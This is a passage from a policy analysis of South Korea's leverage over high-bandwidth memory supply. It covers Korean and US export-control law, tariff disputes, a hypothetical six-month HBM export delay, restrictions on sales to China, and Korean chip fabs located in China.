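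Two laws matter most. The *Foreign Trade Act* (2016) makes free trade the rule but lets the industry minister restrict exports in specified circumstances. The *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022) covers technologies the government designates as strategic, including advanced DRAM.

| Provision | What it covers | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Trade Act, Article 5 | Goods in general | Restrict or ban exports in listed circumstances, including when a partner burdens Korean trade unfairly |
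| Foreign Trade Act, Article 11 | Goods the minister designates | Require approval and limit quantity, price and destination |
| Foreign Trade Act, Article 19 | Strategic goods | Require a permit to export |
| Special Measures Act, Article 10 | Items related to strategic technology | Adjust production and supply plans for up to six months |
| Special Measures Act, Article 12 | Strategic technology itself | Approve or refuse its sale or transfer abroad |

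Article 5 of the trade act comes closest to a power to retaliate. If Washington imposed a discriminatory tariff on Korean chips, the minister could cite it to restrict exports. However, Article 3 requires the government to limit any restriction permitted by a treaty to the minimum needed for its purpose. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also generally forbid export bans, with exceptions for security and a few other purposes.

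Article 19 requires exporters of strategic goods to obtain the minister's permission, as Hyung (2020) explains in *The scope of export that requires permission under the Foreign Trade Act*. Violators can face prosecution, according to the Korean law firm Yulchon (2026). Such controls serve a narrower purpose, mainly keeping weapons and goods with military uses from people or states that would misuse them, so using them against the country that defends South Korea would be awkward.

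Article 10 of the *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* gives the government more direct control over companies. It can change their production and supply plans, including by giving domestic buyers priority, and order changes to storage and transport. It can also demand data from them. Memory makers know much about their customers' plans, so this gives Seoul a small version of the panopticon effect. But the government can use these powers only in an emergency, when officials fear both a supply disruption and serious harm to the national economy, for example from a natural disaster or a sudden change in trade conditions. A committee chaired by the prime minister and then the State Council (the cabinet) must deliberate first, and the government must end the measure once the grounds for it disappear. A company could argue in court that Seoul had created the disruption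 itself.

South Korea's controls on technology are stricter than those on chips but less useful for bargaining with chip buyers. The main protection law aims to stop vital technology from reaching foreigners without the government's knowledge, according to CSET's translation, *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023). According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a company that holds a "national core technology" needs prior approval to transfer it abroad if the state helped fund the research, and otherwise must file a report. The special measures act requires approval for designated strategic technologies whether or not the state helped fund them. Seoul could use these powers to slow the transfer of HBM know-how to an American plant, but they do not cover finished HBM stacks.

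If Seoul used any of these powers, it would also undermine its own trade defence. In response to an American accusation that the state drives chip production, the industry ministry insisted in November 2026 that demand and companies' own investment decisions determine output (Lee, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*, 2026). President Lee Jae-myung has been more open about the state's role, and defended government help with infrastructure for a new chip cluster (Yi, *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*, 2026).

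### How far shareholders and contracts bind the companies

Samsung and SK hynix are private companies, and their directors would not willingly give up sales for a diplomatic aim. AMCHAM Korea, the American chamber of commerce in Seoul, notes that recent changes to South Korea's Commercial Act have widened directors' fiduciary duties. SK hynix listed shares on Nasdaq in July 2026, so it now also answers to American investors and securities law. A quiet request from the president's office would therefore put directors in a difficult position. A formal order would protect them better, because they could show that they had no choice, but it would also make clear that the government was responsible.

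Long-term contracts work in a similar way. Li reports that Samsung will probably enter 2027 with about 80% of its planned memory output under such contracts. If Samsung chose to withhold deliveries, it would owe damages. Supply contracts often excuse a seller whose government forbids shipment, so a legal order might remove that liability, but it would not repair the relationship with the customer.

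### What Korean fabs need from abroad

The fifth condition is the hardest for South Korea to meet. Its fabs rely heavily on three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, for machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. These companies also supply spare parts and maintenance engineers, and they withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days of the US controls of October 2022. The leading chip-design programs also come from American companies, Cadence and Synopsys. A fab can run for some time without new machines, but its output would start to fall much sooner without parts and services.

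ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the newest DRAM. The machines contain American technology, so Washington as well as The Hague can influence where they go. Japan supplies specialised chemicals and many other machines. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Semiconductor* lists equipment, materials, parts and advanced packaging among the areas where South Korea remains less developed. The agency promotes American exports and presents these gaps as sales opportunities, but South Korea does depend on foreign suppliers.

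Washington could not cut off Korean fabs without hurting American data centres, which need ordinary DRAM from those fabs as well as HBM. A complete ban on chipmaking tools would turn an HBM shortage into a general memory shortage. The United States could instead put pressure on Korean fabs in China, which depend on US licences, or raise tariffs on other Korean goods.

TSMC could also disrupt Korean sales, since it supplies SK hynix's base dies and usually packages HBM from both SK hynix and Samsung. But it would lose work if Korean memory stopped arriving, so it has little reason to threaten those sales.

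Nvidia can punish a supplier by moving orders to a competitor, and Samsung's recent gains have come mostly at SK hynix's expense. The threat works well against one company, but it would be weak if Samsung and SK hynix acted together, because only Micron would be left. Nvidia could best respond to a joint Korean cut-off later, when it chose suppliers for its next generation of accelerators.

Several possible coalition members hold something the others need. If South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands acted together, they would have far more bargaining power with Washington than Seoul has alone. But they would need a common purpose, and in 2019 Japan used its position as a supplier against South Korea.

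### Japan's export curbs of 2019

South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Tokyo held that a 1965 agreement had settled such claims. In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that carry a chip's pattern; hydrogen fluoride, used for etching and cleaning; and fluorinated polyimide, used in displays. Approval could take about 90 days. Japan called this an export security measure and denied retaliating. A month later it decided to remove South Korea from its list of trusted destinations.

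Japan met the first two conditions in photoresists at least as well as South Korea does in HBM, since it supplied about nine-tenths of Korean imports. Even so, the Korean fabs kept running. Japan approved some shipments within weeks, and Korean companies drew on stocks and found other sources. The South Korean government paid for domestic alternatives and strengthened its support for materials, parts and equipment. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, counts the law dedicated to that field among South Korea's economic-security legislation. Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020.

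Seoul resisted, complaining to the WTO and threatening to end a military intelligence agreement with Tokyo. Japan lifted the special licensing only in March 2023, after a new Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, proposed that a Korean foundation pay the compensation. Relations improved after a change of government and nearly four years after the curbs began, so the improvement is weak evidence that the curbs worked.

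Japan never stopped shipments altogether, and a full cut-off of photoresist might have forced a quicker settlement. But the case shows that a licensing delay can drive away the supplier's customers without changing the target's policy. A Korean delay would also be harder to defend because South Korea complained to the WTO about much the same practice.

### Tariffs and the 2025 trade terms

American tariff policy offers a more direct test of whether HBM protects South Korea. In October 2025 Seoul pledged $350 billion of investment in exchange for a cut in US tariffs on Korean goods from 25% to 15% (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan later cited a joint fact sheet from November, which covered chips, as a basis for the understanding that South Korea would not be at a disadvantage to its competitors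 (The Korea Times, *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged*, 2026). Stan (2026) points out in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* that this promises parity, not exemption. Washington could therefore raise chip tariffs on South Korea if it raised them on everyone.

In January 2026 President Trump announced a return to 25% tariffs because the National Assembly had not approved the deal, according to Benzinga's *Why Trump's South Korea Tariffs Add Fuel To Memory-Chip Crunch*. The following month the US Supreme Court struck down the country-specific "reciprocal" tariffs. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices, and in July announced a duty of up to 12.5% over forced labour. In November the US trade negotiator's office found that excess manufacturing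 capacity in 14 economies also burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). The duty it proposed would bring the total on Korean goods back to 15%, or to as much as 25% if consultations fail. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

The best evidence that HBM helped comes from Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, which reports that Washington put tariffs on advanced memory on hold once it became clear how essential the Korean product was. The same report notes that Samsung and SK hynix were left with an investment bill of hundreds of trillions of won. The 15% ceiling is poor evidence of Korean leverage, because the proposal gives the same ceiling to the European Union and Switzerland, neither of which makes HBM. The November draft's treatment of chips is not clearly a favour either, because it exempts semiconductors already subject to national-security tariffs under another law, Section 232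 (박, 권 and 황, *美, 호남 반도체 클러스터 지목…'과잉생산 관세' 韓 산업계 새 변수*, 2026).

A chip tariff would also cost American buyers money, which gives South Korea some protection even if Seoul makes no threats. An industry source told 박 and colleagues that this made extra chip duties unlikely. Much Korean memory reaches the United States inside products assembled elsewhere, including China, Taiwan and Vietnam (Malay Mail, 2025). AMRO (2026), a regional economic research body, therefore expects a tariff on chips alone to affect only part of the trade and considers a tariff that also covers finished electronics more dangerous.

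The trade analyst Troy Stangarone argues that South Korea's dominance in HBM gives it enough leverage to hold firm and expect Washington to honour the deal, according to Asia News Network's *When the chips are down*. KEI's *Memory Serves* (2025) presents the same dominance as a reason for cooperation with the United States. The two positions are compatible because neither depends on a threat to stop shipments.

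Dominance can also attract pressure. In a notice published on 3 December, the United States complained that two Korean companies held more than 70% of the DRAM market and 51% of NAND sales. The next day, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies that do not build plants in the United States, as Lee reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (2026).

### The plants in Indiana and Texas

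SK hynix broke ground on a $4 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, in August 2026. The plant will package HBM and include a research line. Mass production is due in the second half of 2029, so the plant will not affect supply before then. Even once it opens, it will need DRAM dies. If these come from South Korea, Seoul could stop production by withholding them, though it could not easily recall finished stacks already in the United States.

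Samsung's complex in Taylor, Texas, is a contract-manufacturing site for processors and other logic chips. Tesla agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion worth of chips from it, and Samsung planned to begin operations there during 2026. The plant makes Samsung more useful to American chip designers, but it does not replace a memory fab.

Neither project has satisfied Washington. In July it was pressing both companies for more American production, as Lee reported in *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US* (2026), and in September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeated the tariff warning, according to The Korea Daily's *US semiconductor tariffs* (2026). The companies' plans at home are much larger. The government announced in June that four fabs would be built in the south-western Honam region with investment of 800 trillion won, roughly $600 billion. SK hynix's Indiana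 plant costs less than 1% of that. Solidigm's New York project is also gone, so the companies have less new American investment to offer in the next round of talks.

### A six-month delay in HBM exports

Suppose that in early 2027 Washington imposes a steep chip tariff, and Seoul responds by ordering a six-month delay in HBM shipments to American customers. The order would have to name the customers rather than name the United States as the destination, because much of Nvidia's memory goes first to Taiwan for packaging.

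Chip designers and their packagers would hold some stock. With six weeks' worth, they could build at the normal rate for six weeks. For the other 20 weeks they would depend on Micron, which could equip about 18% of planned output:

(6 + 0.18 × 20) ÷ 26 ≈ 37%

They would lose nearly two-thirds of the accelerators planned for those six months. This estimate depends on an assumption about how much memory they have in stock. With no stock, output would be 18% of plan, and with three months' worth it would be 59%. Designers could stretch the supply by fitting less memory to each accelerator, but they would have to test the new versions first.

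The Korean companies' direct loss would be easier to bear. Bernstein estimates their combined HBM revenue at $16.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about an eighth of their DRAM revenue. Assuming American designers account for nine-tenths of that HBM revenue, six months of sales to them would come to about $29 billion. The companies could store the finished stacks and move wafers to ordinary DRAM, as SK hynix did during its HBM4 delay. Each converted wafer would yield many more bits to sell in a tight market.

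| Period | American buyers | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–6 | Designers build from stock, and prices rise | Companies store HBM, and Washington prepares its response |
| Weeks 7–13 | Accelerator output falls to what Micron can equip | Companies have forgone about $15 billion in sales by the end of the quarter |
| Months 4–6 | New data centres wait for accelerators, and Micron wins long contracts | Converted wafers bring in DRAM revenue, while retaliation spreads to other industries |
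| Afterwards | Packaging limits how fast designers can catch up | Stored HBM sells slowly, and customers favour Micron for new designs |

Accelerators already installed would keep working, so the delay would only slow the growth of American computing. But designers would be about 16 weeks' output behind, and if packaging plants could run only 10% above their normal rate, catching up would take more than three years.

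Retaliation would probably decide the outcome. KEI puts trade in goods and services between the United States and South Korea at $239.6 billion in 2024, almost four times what the Korean companies earn from HBM a year at the present rate. Washington could raise tariffs on cars within weeks. It could also slow tool licences or question its defence commitments, and South Korea has no substitute for American protection against the North. American cloud companies would press for a settlement too, so the White House could not wait indefinitely. But Seoul would have risked its whole relationship with its ally over one product. Both governments know this before any threat is made, so a deliberate cut-off is hard to believe except in response to something worse.

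### Priority for some buyers in a shortage

A milder option is to influence who receives scarce memory first. In a shortage, manufacturers already have to choose between customers, so a small preference would be hard to detect and would not stop anyone's production. The government could also offer priority as a reward.

Contracts limit how much memory the government could steer. UBS forecasts that the two companies will ship 80% of the world's HBM bits. If 20% of each company's HBM remained uncommitted in 2027, about 16% of world supply would be available, close to Micron's whole expected share. The 16% is probably an upper limit, because Samsung's figure covers all memory and buyers are likely to have reserved a larger share of the HBM.

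Seoul would also need the chip designers' cooperation to favour an ally, because Nvidia and its competitors buy the HBM, while governments and cloud companies buy the accelerators. Seoul could help one designer over another, but it could not by itself send more computing power to Japan or Canada. To speed up Japan's planned national AI data centre, for instance, it would need Nvidia to promise the additional accelerators to that project. Nvidia might agree in return for earlier or more certain HBM supply.

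Article 10 mentions priority for domestic buyers but not for foreign partners, and it applies only in an emergency. A voluntary agreement with the companies would be safer, perhaps with the government sharing the cost of new capacity reserved for coalition projects. American officials might still object that the state was directing the market, but they would have less reason to retaliate if American companies still received the deliveries already under contract.

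## Keeping HBM from China

A coalition would benefit both from using Korean HBM and from keeping it out of China. US law has barred Samsung, SK hynix and Micron from selling HBM to Chinese companies since December 2024. Chinese accelerators are now short of memory, but China's largest DRAM maker has started to produce small amounts of HBM. The ban has delayed China, though the length of the delay is not yet known.

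### How denial differs from supply

Producers can keep HBM from China simply by refusing to sell it, whereas supplying more HBM takes new fabs and years of work. They lose little revenue by refusing during a shortage, because other buyers will take the same stacks. But every producer has to refuse, because China's accelerator makers need a small part of world output and one willing seller could supply most of what they want. Before the ban, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were the only known producers of HBM, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026). Keeping HBM from China therefore requires the cooperation of both Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix.

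American law already obliges Korean memory makers to refuse to sell HBM to China, so Seoul cannot offer their refusal as a favour. The Korean government can add enforcement at home by checking exports, sharing information about suspicious buyers and prosecuting people who take memory technology to China.

### The US rule of 2 December 2024

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, introduced the ban in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It reasoned that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so restricting it would slow China's attempts to make them. The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters had until the end of the month to comply with the HBM provisions.

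The rule identifies HBM by its bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB per second ÷ area in square millimetres

The rule controls any stack or package with bandwidth above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. If the limit applied to bandwidth alone, a chip designer could use more small stacks, each just below it. The definition also covers stacked memory that doesn't follow JEDEC's HBM standards. Every HBM stack in production in 2024 exceeded the threshold, while ordinary DRAM falls far below it. The table applies the threshold to an illustrative stack of 110 square millimetres, a realistic size.

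| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 GB/s | 2.3 | Controlled, with a narrow exception |
| HBM2E | 460 GB/s | 4.2 | Controlled |
| HBM3E | 1,250 GB/s | 11.4 | Controlled |
| HBM4 | 2,000 GB/s | 18.2 | Controlled |

US export controls cover HBM stacks made in South Korea through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's client note, explains that foreign-made HBM is subject to US controls if it meets the rule's product and end-user tests. Korean HBM meets the product test because its makers use American tools.

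An exporter needs a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. It also needs one to send HBM anywhere else if it knows the stacks are for a company that has its headquarters, or whose parent does, in one of those places. For shipments into China, the bureau presumes approval if the recipient belongs to a company based outside the embargoed countries, and otherwise presumes denial. Samsung could therefore expect a licence to send HBM to its own plant in China, but not to sell it to Huawei, the Chinese technology group that designs the Ascend accelerators.

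The exception covers stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre, which in practice means HBM2, which Samsung first made in volume in 2016. Companies from the United States and listed allies, including South Korea, may ship these stacks to a packaging site in China without a licence. The designer of the finished chip must have bought the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the site. A site that does not belong to an American or allied company must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping any more.

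The rule also restricts machines for making HBM. It covers tools that etch through-silicon vias quickly and evenly, and tools that expose the vias afterwards. Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies received an exemption for tools made on their territory, because their governments could control such exports themselves. South Korea did not, so Korean toolmakers need US licences to sell these tools to China unless Seoul adopts equivalent controls. Adopting them is one way Seoul could make denying HBM to China its own policy.

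### HBM already packaged with a processor

Once a manufacturer has packaged HBM with a processor, the bureau classifies the combined product by its computing performance rather than as HBM, because it considered the existing controls on processors sufficient. A stack attached only to its base die still counts as HBM.

Korean memory can enter China lawfully inside an accelerator. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market with limited arithmetic speed but 96 GB of HBM3, which suited it to decode, the phase of running a model that memory limits most. The US government began requiring a licence for H20 sales to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow sales again.

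In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to more powerful chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the volume shipped to US customers. Exporters must also show that the orders will not divert foundry capacity from American customers. Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM3E, so for every 100,000 H200s sold in the United States, Nvidia could ship up to 50,000 to China, containing 300,000 stacks. A Korean company that sold those stacks directly to a Chinese chip designer would break the law. Washington still decides how much Korean memory China receives, and American processor companies earn the revenue.

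### What Korean companies sold before the ban

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies including Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in anticipation of the rule. One of its sources estimated that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, which was then two generations behind the most advanced HBM. SK hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia. It says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020 (Stan 2026, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*).

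SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million HBM stacks before the ban. Each Huawei Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight, so the stockpile would equip about 1.6 million accelerators, or two years of production at 800,000 a year. On those numbers, the ban would hardly have affected Huawei's output in 2025, and evidence from late 2026 is a much better test of its effect.

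### Huawei's accelerators and their memory

By November 2026 there were signs of an HBM shortage in China. An investigation by the technology news site The Information, cited by Stan, found that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. A chip broker in Shenzhen told the site that a stack of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the memory for an accelerator with eight stacks would cost about $32,000.

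Smugglers still bring Korean HBM into China in unknown quantities, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. Samsung and SK hynix say they comply with the export rules. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous dealers, so the exact price the article gives deserves little weight. But the article also reports that buyers pay several times the old price and that Huawei sends its customers to look for parts, which would not happen if legal supplies were plentiful.

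Huawei also has its own brand of HBM. In September 2025 it announced the Ascend 950PR, with 128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB per second, and the 950DT, with 144 GB at 4 TB per second. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, notes that Huawei ships this HBM without naming its source. A Chinese manufacturer may have made the DRAM dies, or Huawei may have had imported dies restacked, in which case the product is weak evidence of Chinese manufacturing ability.

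The memory Huawei has announced is well behind Nvidia's, whatever its origin. The 950DT has half the capacity of a Rubin GPU and about a fifth of the bandwidth. Eight 950DTs running a dense 400-billion-parameter model for one user could take at most 80 decoding steps per second, compared with 384 for eight Rubin GPUs. Huawei can make up the difference by linking more accelerators together, but that requires more HBM.

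### CXMT's first HBM3E

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the Chinese producer most likely to replace Korean supply. EconoTimes reports that CXMT is making HBM3E in limited amounts and sent engineering samples to the chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head in October 2026. CXMT prints the chips with deep ultraviolet lithography, which is older than EUV. Its yield is reportedly 20–30%, against roughly 70% at SK hynix, but EconoTimes gives no source for either figure, so both are rough at best.

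If the yields are right, CXMT has to start between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many stacks as SK hynix for each one it can sell. Small improvements in the success rate of each layer would narrow the gap quickly. If every failure happens during stacking and each stack has eight memory layers, a 25% yield for CXMT would mean that each layer succeeds about 84% of the time, while a 70% yield for SK hynix would mean about 96%. Taller stacks would widen the gap. At the same success rates, 13% of CXMT's 12-high stacks would work, compared with 59% of SK hynix's.

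Downing writes that no Chinese maker has HBM in volume yet, which seems to conflict with reports that production has begun. Both can be true of CXMT, which had reached engineering samples by October but not volume production by late November. Samples let a customer check whether the memory works with its processor, and volume production starts only after the customer has approved the product and placed orders. SK hynix's trouble with HBM4 showed that even an experienced producer can lose months at that stage. The main uncertainty is Huawei's memory. If its dies turn out to be Chinese and Huawei is shipping large numbers of accelerators, then some Chinese company is further ahead than CXMT.

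CXMT could enter the HBM market despite low yield if it were willing to waste wafers. Its three main fabs can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. If it gave 5% of that capacity, or 15,000 wafers a month, to HBM3E and got 500 dies from each wafer, it would make 7.5 million dies a month.

15,000 × 500 ÷ 8 × 25% ≈ 234,000 good stacks a month

That would equip about 350,000 accelerators a year with eight stacks each, or nearly a million at SK hynix's yield. CXMT would also need enough stacking equipment, which the 2024 rule makes harder to buy, and it would give up sales of ordinary DRAM at record prices. The same trade-off has tempted SK hynix to delay its HBM expansion. The Chinese government could push CXMT to accept the loss if it cared more about accelerators than about the company's profits.

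### Korean technology passed to Chinese companies

Controls on finished HBM stacks do not stop engineers from taking jobs in China and bringing memory technology with them. Korean courts have dealt with several such cases, and the technology taken included the ordinary DRAM processes on which HBM depends.

- In January 2024 prosecutors charged a former Samsung department head, surnamed Kim, with passing the company's 18-nanometre DRAM process to CXMT after moving there in 2016. A Seoul court sentenced him at first instance in February 2025 to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won.
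- In 2024 prosecutors charged a Chinese woman who had worked at SK hynix with taking about 3,000 printed pages of technical material before she joined Huawei in 2022. A trial court sentenced her that November to 18 months in prison and a fine of 20 million won.
- In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people, including a former Samsung executive, over the same DRAM technology and CXMT. They alleged that one former researcher had copied out hundreds of production steps by hand, and estimated that Samsung lost about 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone.

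The prosecutors' estimate of the loss is open to doubt, because nobody knows how fast CXMT would have developed by itself. Kim's alleged leak began in 2016, and by the time his trial ended in 2025, CXMT was selling DRAM around the world. Prosecution may deter other engineers, but it cannot recover what CXMT has learned. Some useful knowledge also flows from China to South Korea, since Samsung has licensed patents from YMTC, the Chinese flash-memory maker.

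These cases are evidence that Korean companies have a security weakness and that the government punishes breaches. Other coalition members would probably want to know how quickly Korean investigators can act and whether they would share what they find about Chinese recruitment.

### The US rule of November 2026

Controls on hardware do not stop a Chinese company from renting accelerators in a foreign data centre. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

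Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that the rule requires a licence when an exporter knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and the threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The rule also requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned customers. The data-centre control does not cover HBM sold separately, for which the 2024 rule remains the main restriction.

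The new rule affects South Korea mostly through contract manufacturing. US regulations presume that a logic chip made in a 16-nanometre, 14-nanometre or finer process is an advanced AI chip that needs a licence. Until November a manufacturer could rebut the presumption if it checked the chip itself, if the US government had approved the designer, or if an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the basic limit). 이 reports that six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco.

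Only US approval of the designer now suffices if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia, certain other countries of concern or the five newly listed countries. The Korean packagers can still vouch for chips designed elsewhere, but they lose the work of small South-East Asian designers that lacked US approval and relied on them to vouch for their chips. According to 이 (2026), in *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*, the licence requirement applies whatever the chip's destination, so sending the chip to a third country does not avoid it.

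Within days, Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers that they would hold back some processors until US licences arrived, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 박 (2026) in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. The newspaper named Baidu's AI chip business, Kunlun, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as the affected Samsung customers. Samsung did not stop all shipments to them, and the volume is unknown. Phone chips may need licences too. An industry source expected Washington to approve most of those licences but thought the wait could seriously disrupt production.

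Extending the restrictions to contract chip manufacturing costs South Korea more than the HBM ban does. Samsung can sell other customers the HBM that Huawei is barred from buying. But its contract-manufacturing business is much smaller than TSMC's and has fewer customers waiting, so losing an order from Baidu may leave equipment idle.

### Whether denial speeds up Chinese substitutes

Critics argue that export controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls on AI chips a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies on. Nvidia had a commercial interest in looser controls, but his argument is plausible for memory. If Huawei, Cambricon and T-Head could buy Korean HBM3E freely, they would have little reason to test a worse product from a new supplier. Under the ban, CXMT has customers who must put up with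 low yields and high prices while it learns to make HBM. Once it has learned, those customers may not return to Samsung even if Washington lifts the ban.

CXMT's progress gives the critics some support. In 2024 it was working on HBM2, about eight years after Samsung began mass-producing it. It produced HBM3E samples in October 2026, about three years after SK hynix did. Li (2026), in *China memory catch-up broadens*, describes a wider range of planned HBM products, as well as advanced insulating materials that are already in mass production. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 메모리 반도체 역습…2027년 글로벌 공급 판도 흔든다*, calls Chinese producers the biggest variable in the 2027 world memory market.

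Most of CXMT's growth, however, has little to do with the HBM ban, because the company earns its money from ordinary DRAM, which the ban does not cover. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times that of a year earlier (Chen, 2026, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*), but much of that increase came from price rises that lifted every DRAM maker's revenue. CXMT's market share has not risen steadily either. The state-run *China Daily* put it at 10% in the second quarter (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three*), slightly above its 9% in the third.

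Chinese leaders had sought a semiconductor industry free of foreign suppliers for decades before the 2024 ban, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted when it announced the rule, and CXMT was already working on HBM. Continued Korean sales might have slowed that work but would not have ended it. In the meantime, Huawei would have had HBM3E at normal prices for all its accelerators.

Supporters of denial can therefore accept that substitutes are coming and still defend the policy, as long as they can show that China has less computing power during the delay and that the delay matters. The price of HBM in Shenzhen and Huawei's search for memory are good evidence of the first point. The shortage probably restricts the use of Chinese models more than their training, since generating output (decode) depends most heavily on memory. A Chinese developer might still train a frontier model on the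 accelerators it has, then struggle to offer it to hundreds of millions of users or run large numbers of AI agents. Denial would therefore be more useful to a coalition worried about China's total AI capacity than to one worried mainly about a single dangerous model.

South Korea's interest in the ban will change with the memory market. While HBM is scarce, Samsung and SK hynix lose almost nothing by obeying it. In a glut they would want their Chinese customers back, but CXMT might have taken them by then. Seoul would then have a commercial reason to ask for looser rules just when Chinese supply had made the ban less effective.

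## Korean fabs and sales in China, and Beijing's means of pressure

Samsung makes about 40% of its NAND in China, and SK hynix makes a large share of both its DRAM and its NAND there. Beijing could hurt the two companies through these fabs, their Chinese customers or the minerals they import. It has punished other Korean industries but has so far spared memory, probably because Chinese manufacturers needed the chips. Those manufacturers now have more Chinese memory to choose from, so the Korean companies are less safe than they were.

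### Three fabs and how they came to China

| | Xi'an | Wuxi | Dalian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Samsung | SK hynix | SK hynix |
| Product | NAND | DRAM | NAND |
| Share of the owner's output of that product | about 40% | 30–40% | 20–40% |
| Production began | 2014 | 2006 | 2010, under Intel |
| Money involved | about $26 billion invested | $2 billion for the first plant, and much more since | part of a $9 billion purchase |

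The Xi'an share comes from *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026). SK hynix does not publish figures for its Chinese fabs, so the ranges for Wuxi and Dalian come from press and analysts' estimates since 2022. The true shares may have fallen as the company expanded in Korea.

Hynix (now SK hynix) went to Wuxi, near Shanghai, because it was short of money and faced trade barriers. In 2003 the United States and the European Union imposed punitive duties on its Korean-made DRAM because they considered its rescue by creditors a state subsidy. In 2004 it agreed to build a plant in Wuxi with STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker. Local Chinese institutions provided much of the finance through loans and a long lease, and chips made there could avoid the duties. SK hynix later took full control of the plant and opened a large extension in 2019.

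Samsung chose Xi'an for a memory fab in 2012 because it wanted to be close to the factories in China that assembled most of the world's phones and computers. The Korean government approved the technology transfer. A second Xi'an fab began production in 2020.

Intel built the Dalian fab for other chips and later converted it to NAND. SK hynix agreed to buy Intel's NAND business in 2020 and took over the fab at the end of 2021, less than a year before the American controls on chipmaking tools. The fab is still the only one that makes NAND for SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm. China's competition regulator approved the purchase on conditions that limited SK hynix's prices for some data-centre drives, required it to expand their output for five years, and obliged it to help another supplier enter the market. Beijing therefore gained a say in the company's business through an ordinary merger review.

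Both companies also package memory in China. Samsung has a plant in Suzhou, while SK hynix has one in Chongqing and a minority stake in a joint venture in Wuxi. Because these plants can process dies from Korea, closing them would also delay some chips made outside China. The companies could replace the packaging plants sooner than they could replace a fab.

### What Korean companies sell to China

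SK hynix earned more than a third of its revenue from China in 2021 but less than a quarter in 2024, when the American share passed 60%. Most of the change came from Nvidia's purchases of HBM, which grew much faster than sales to China. Samsung's parent company, whose sales to China are mainly chips, sold about 60 trillion won there in 2021, 42 trillion won in the memory slump of 2023 and 65 trillion won in 2024.

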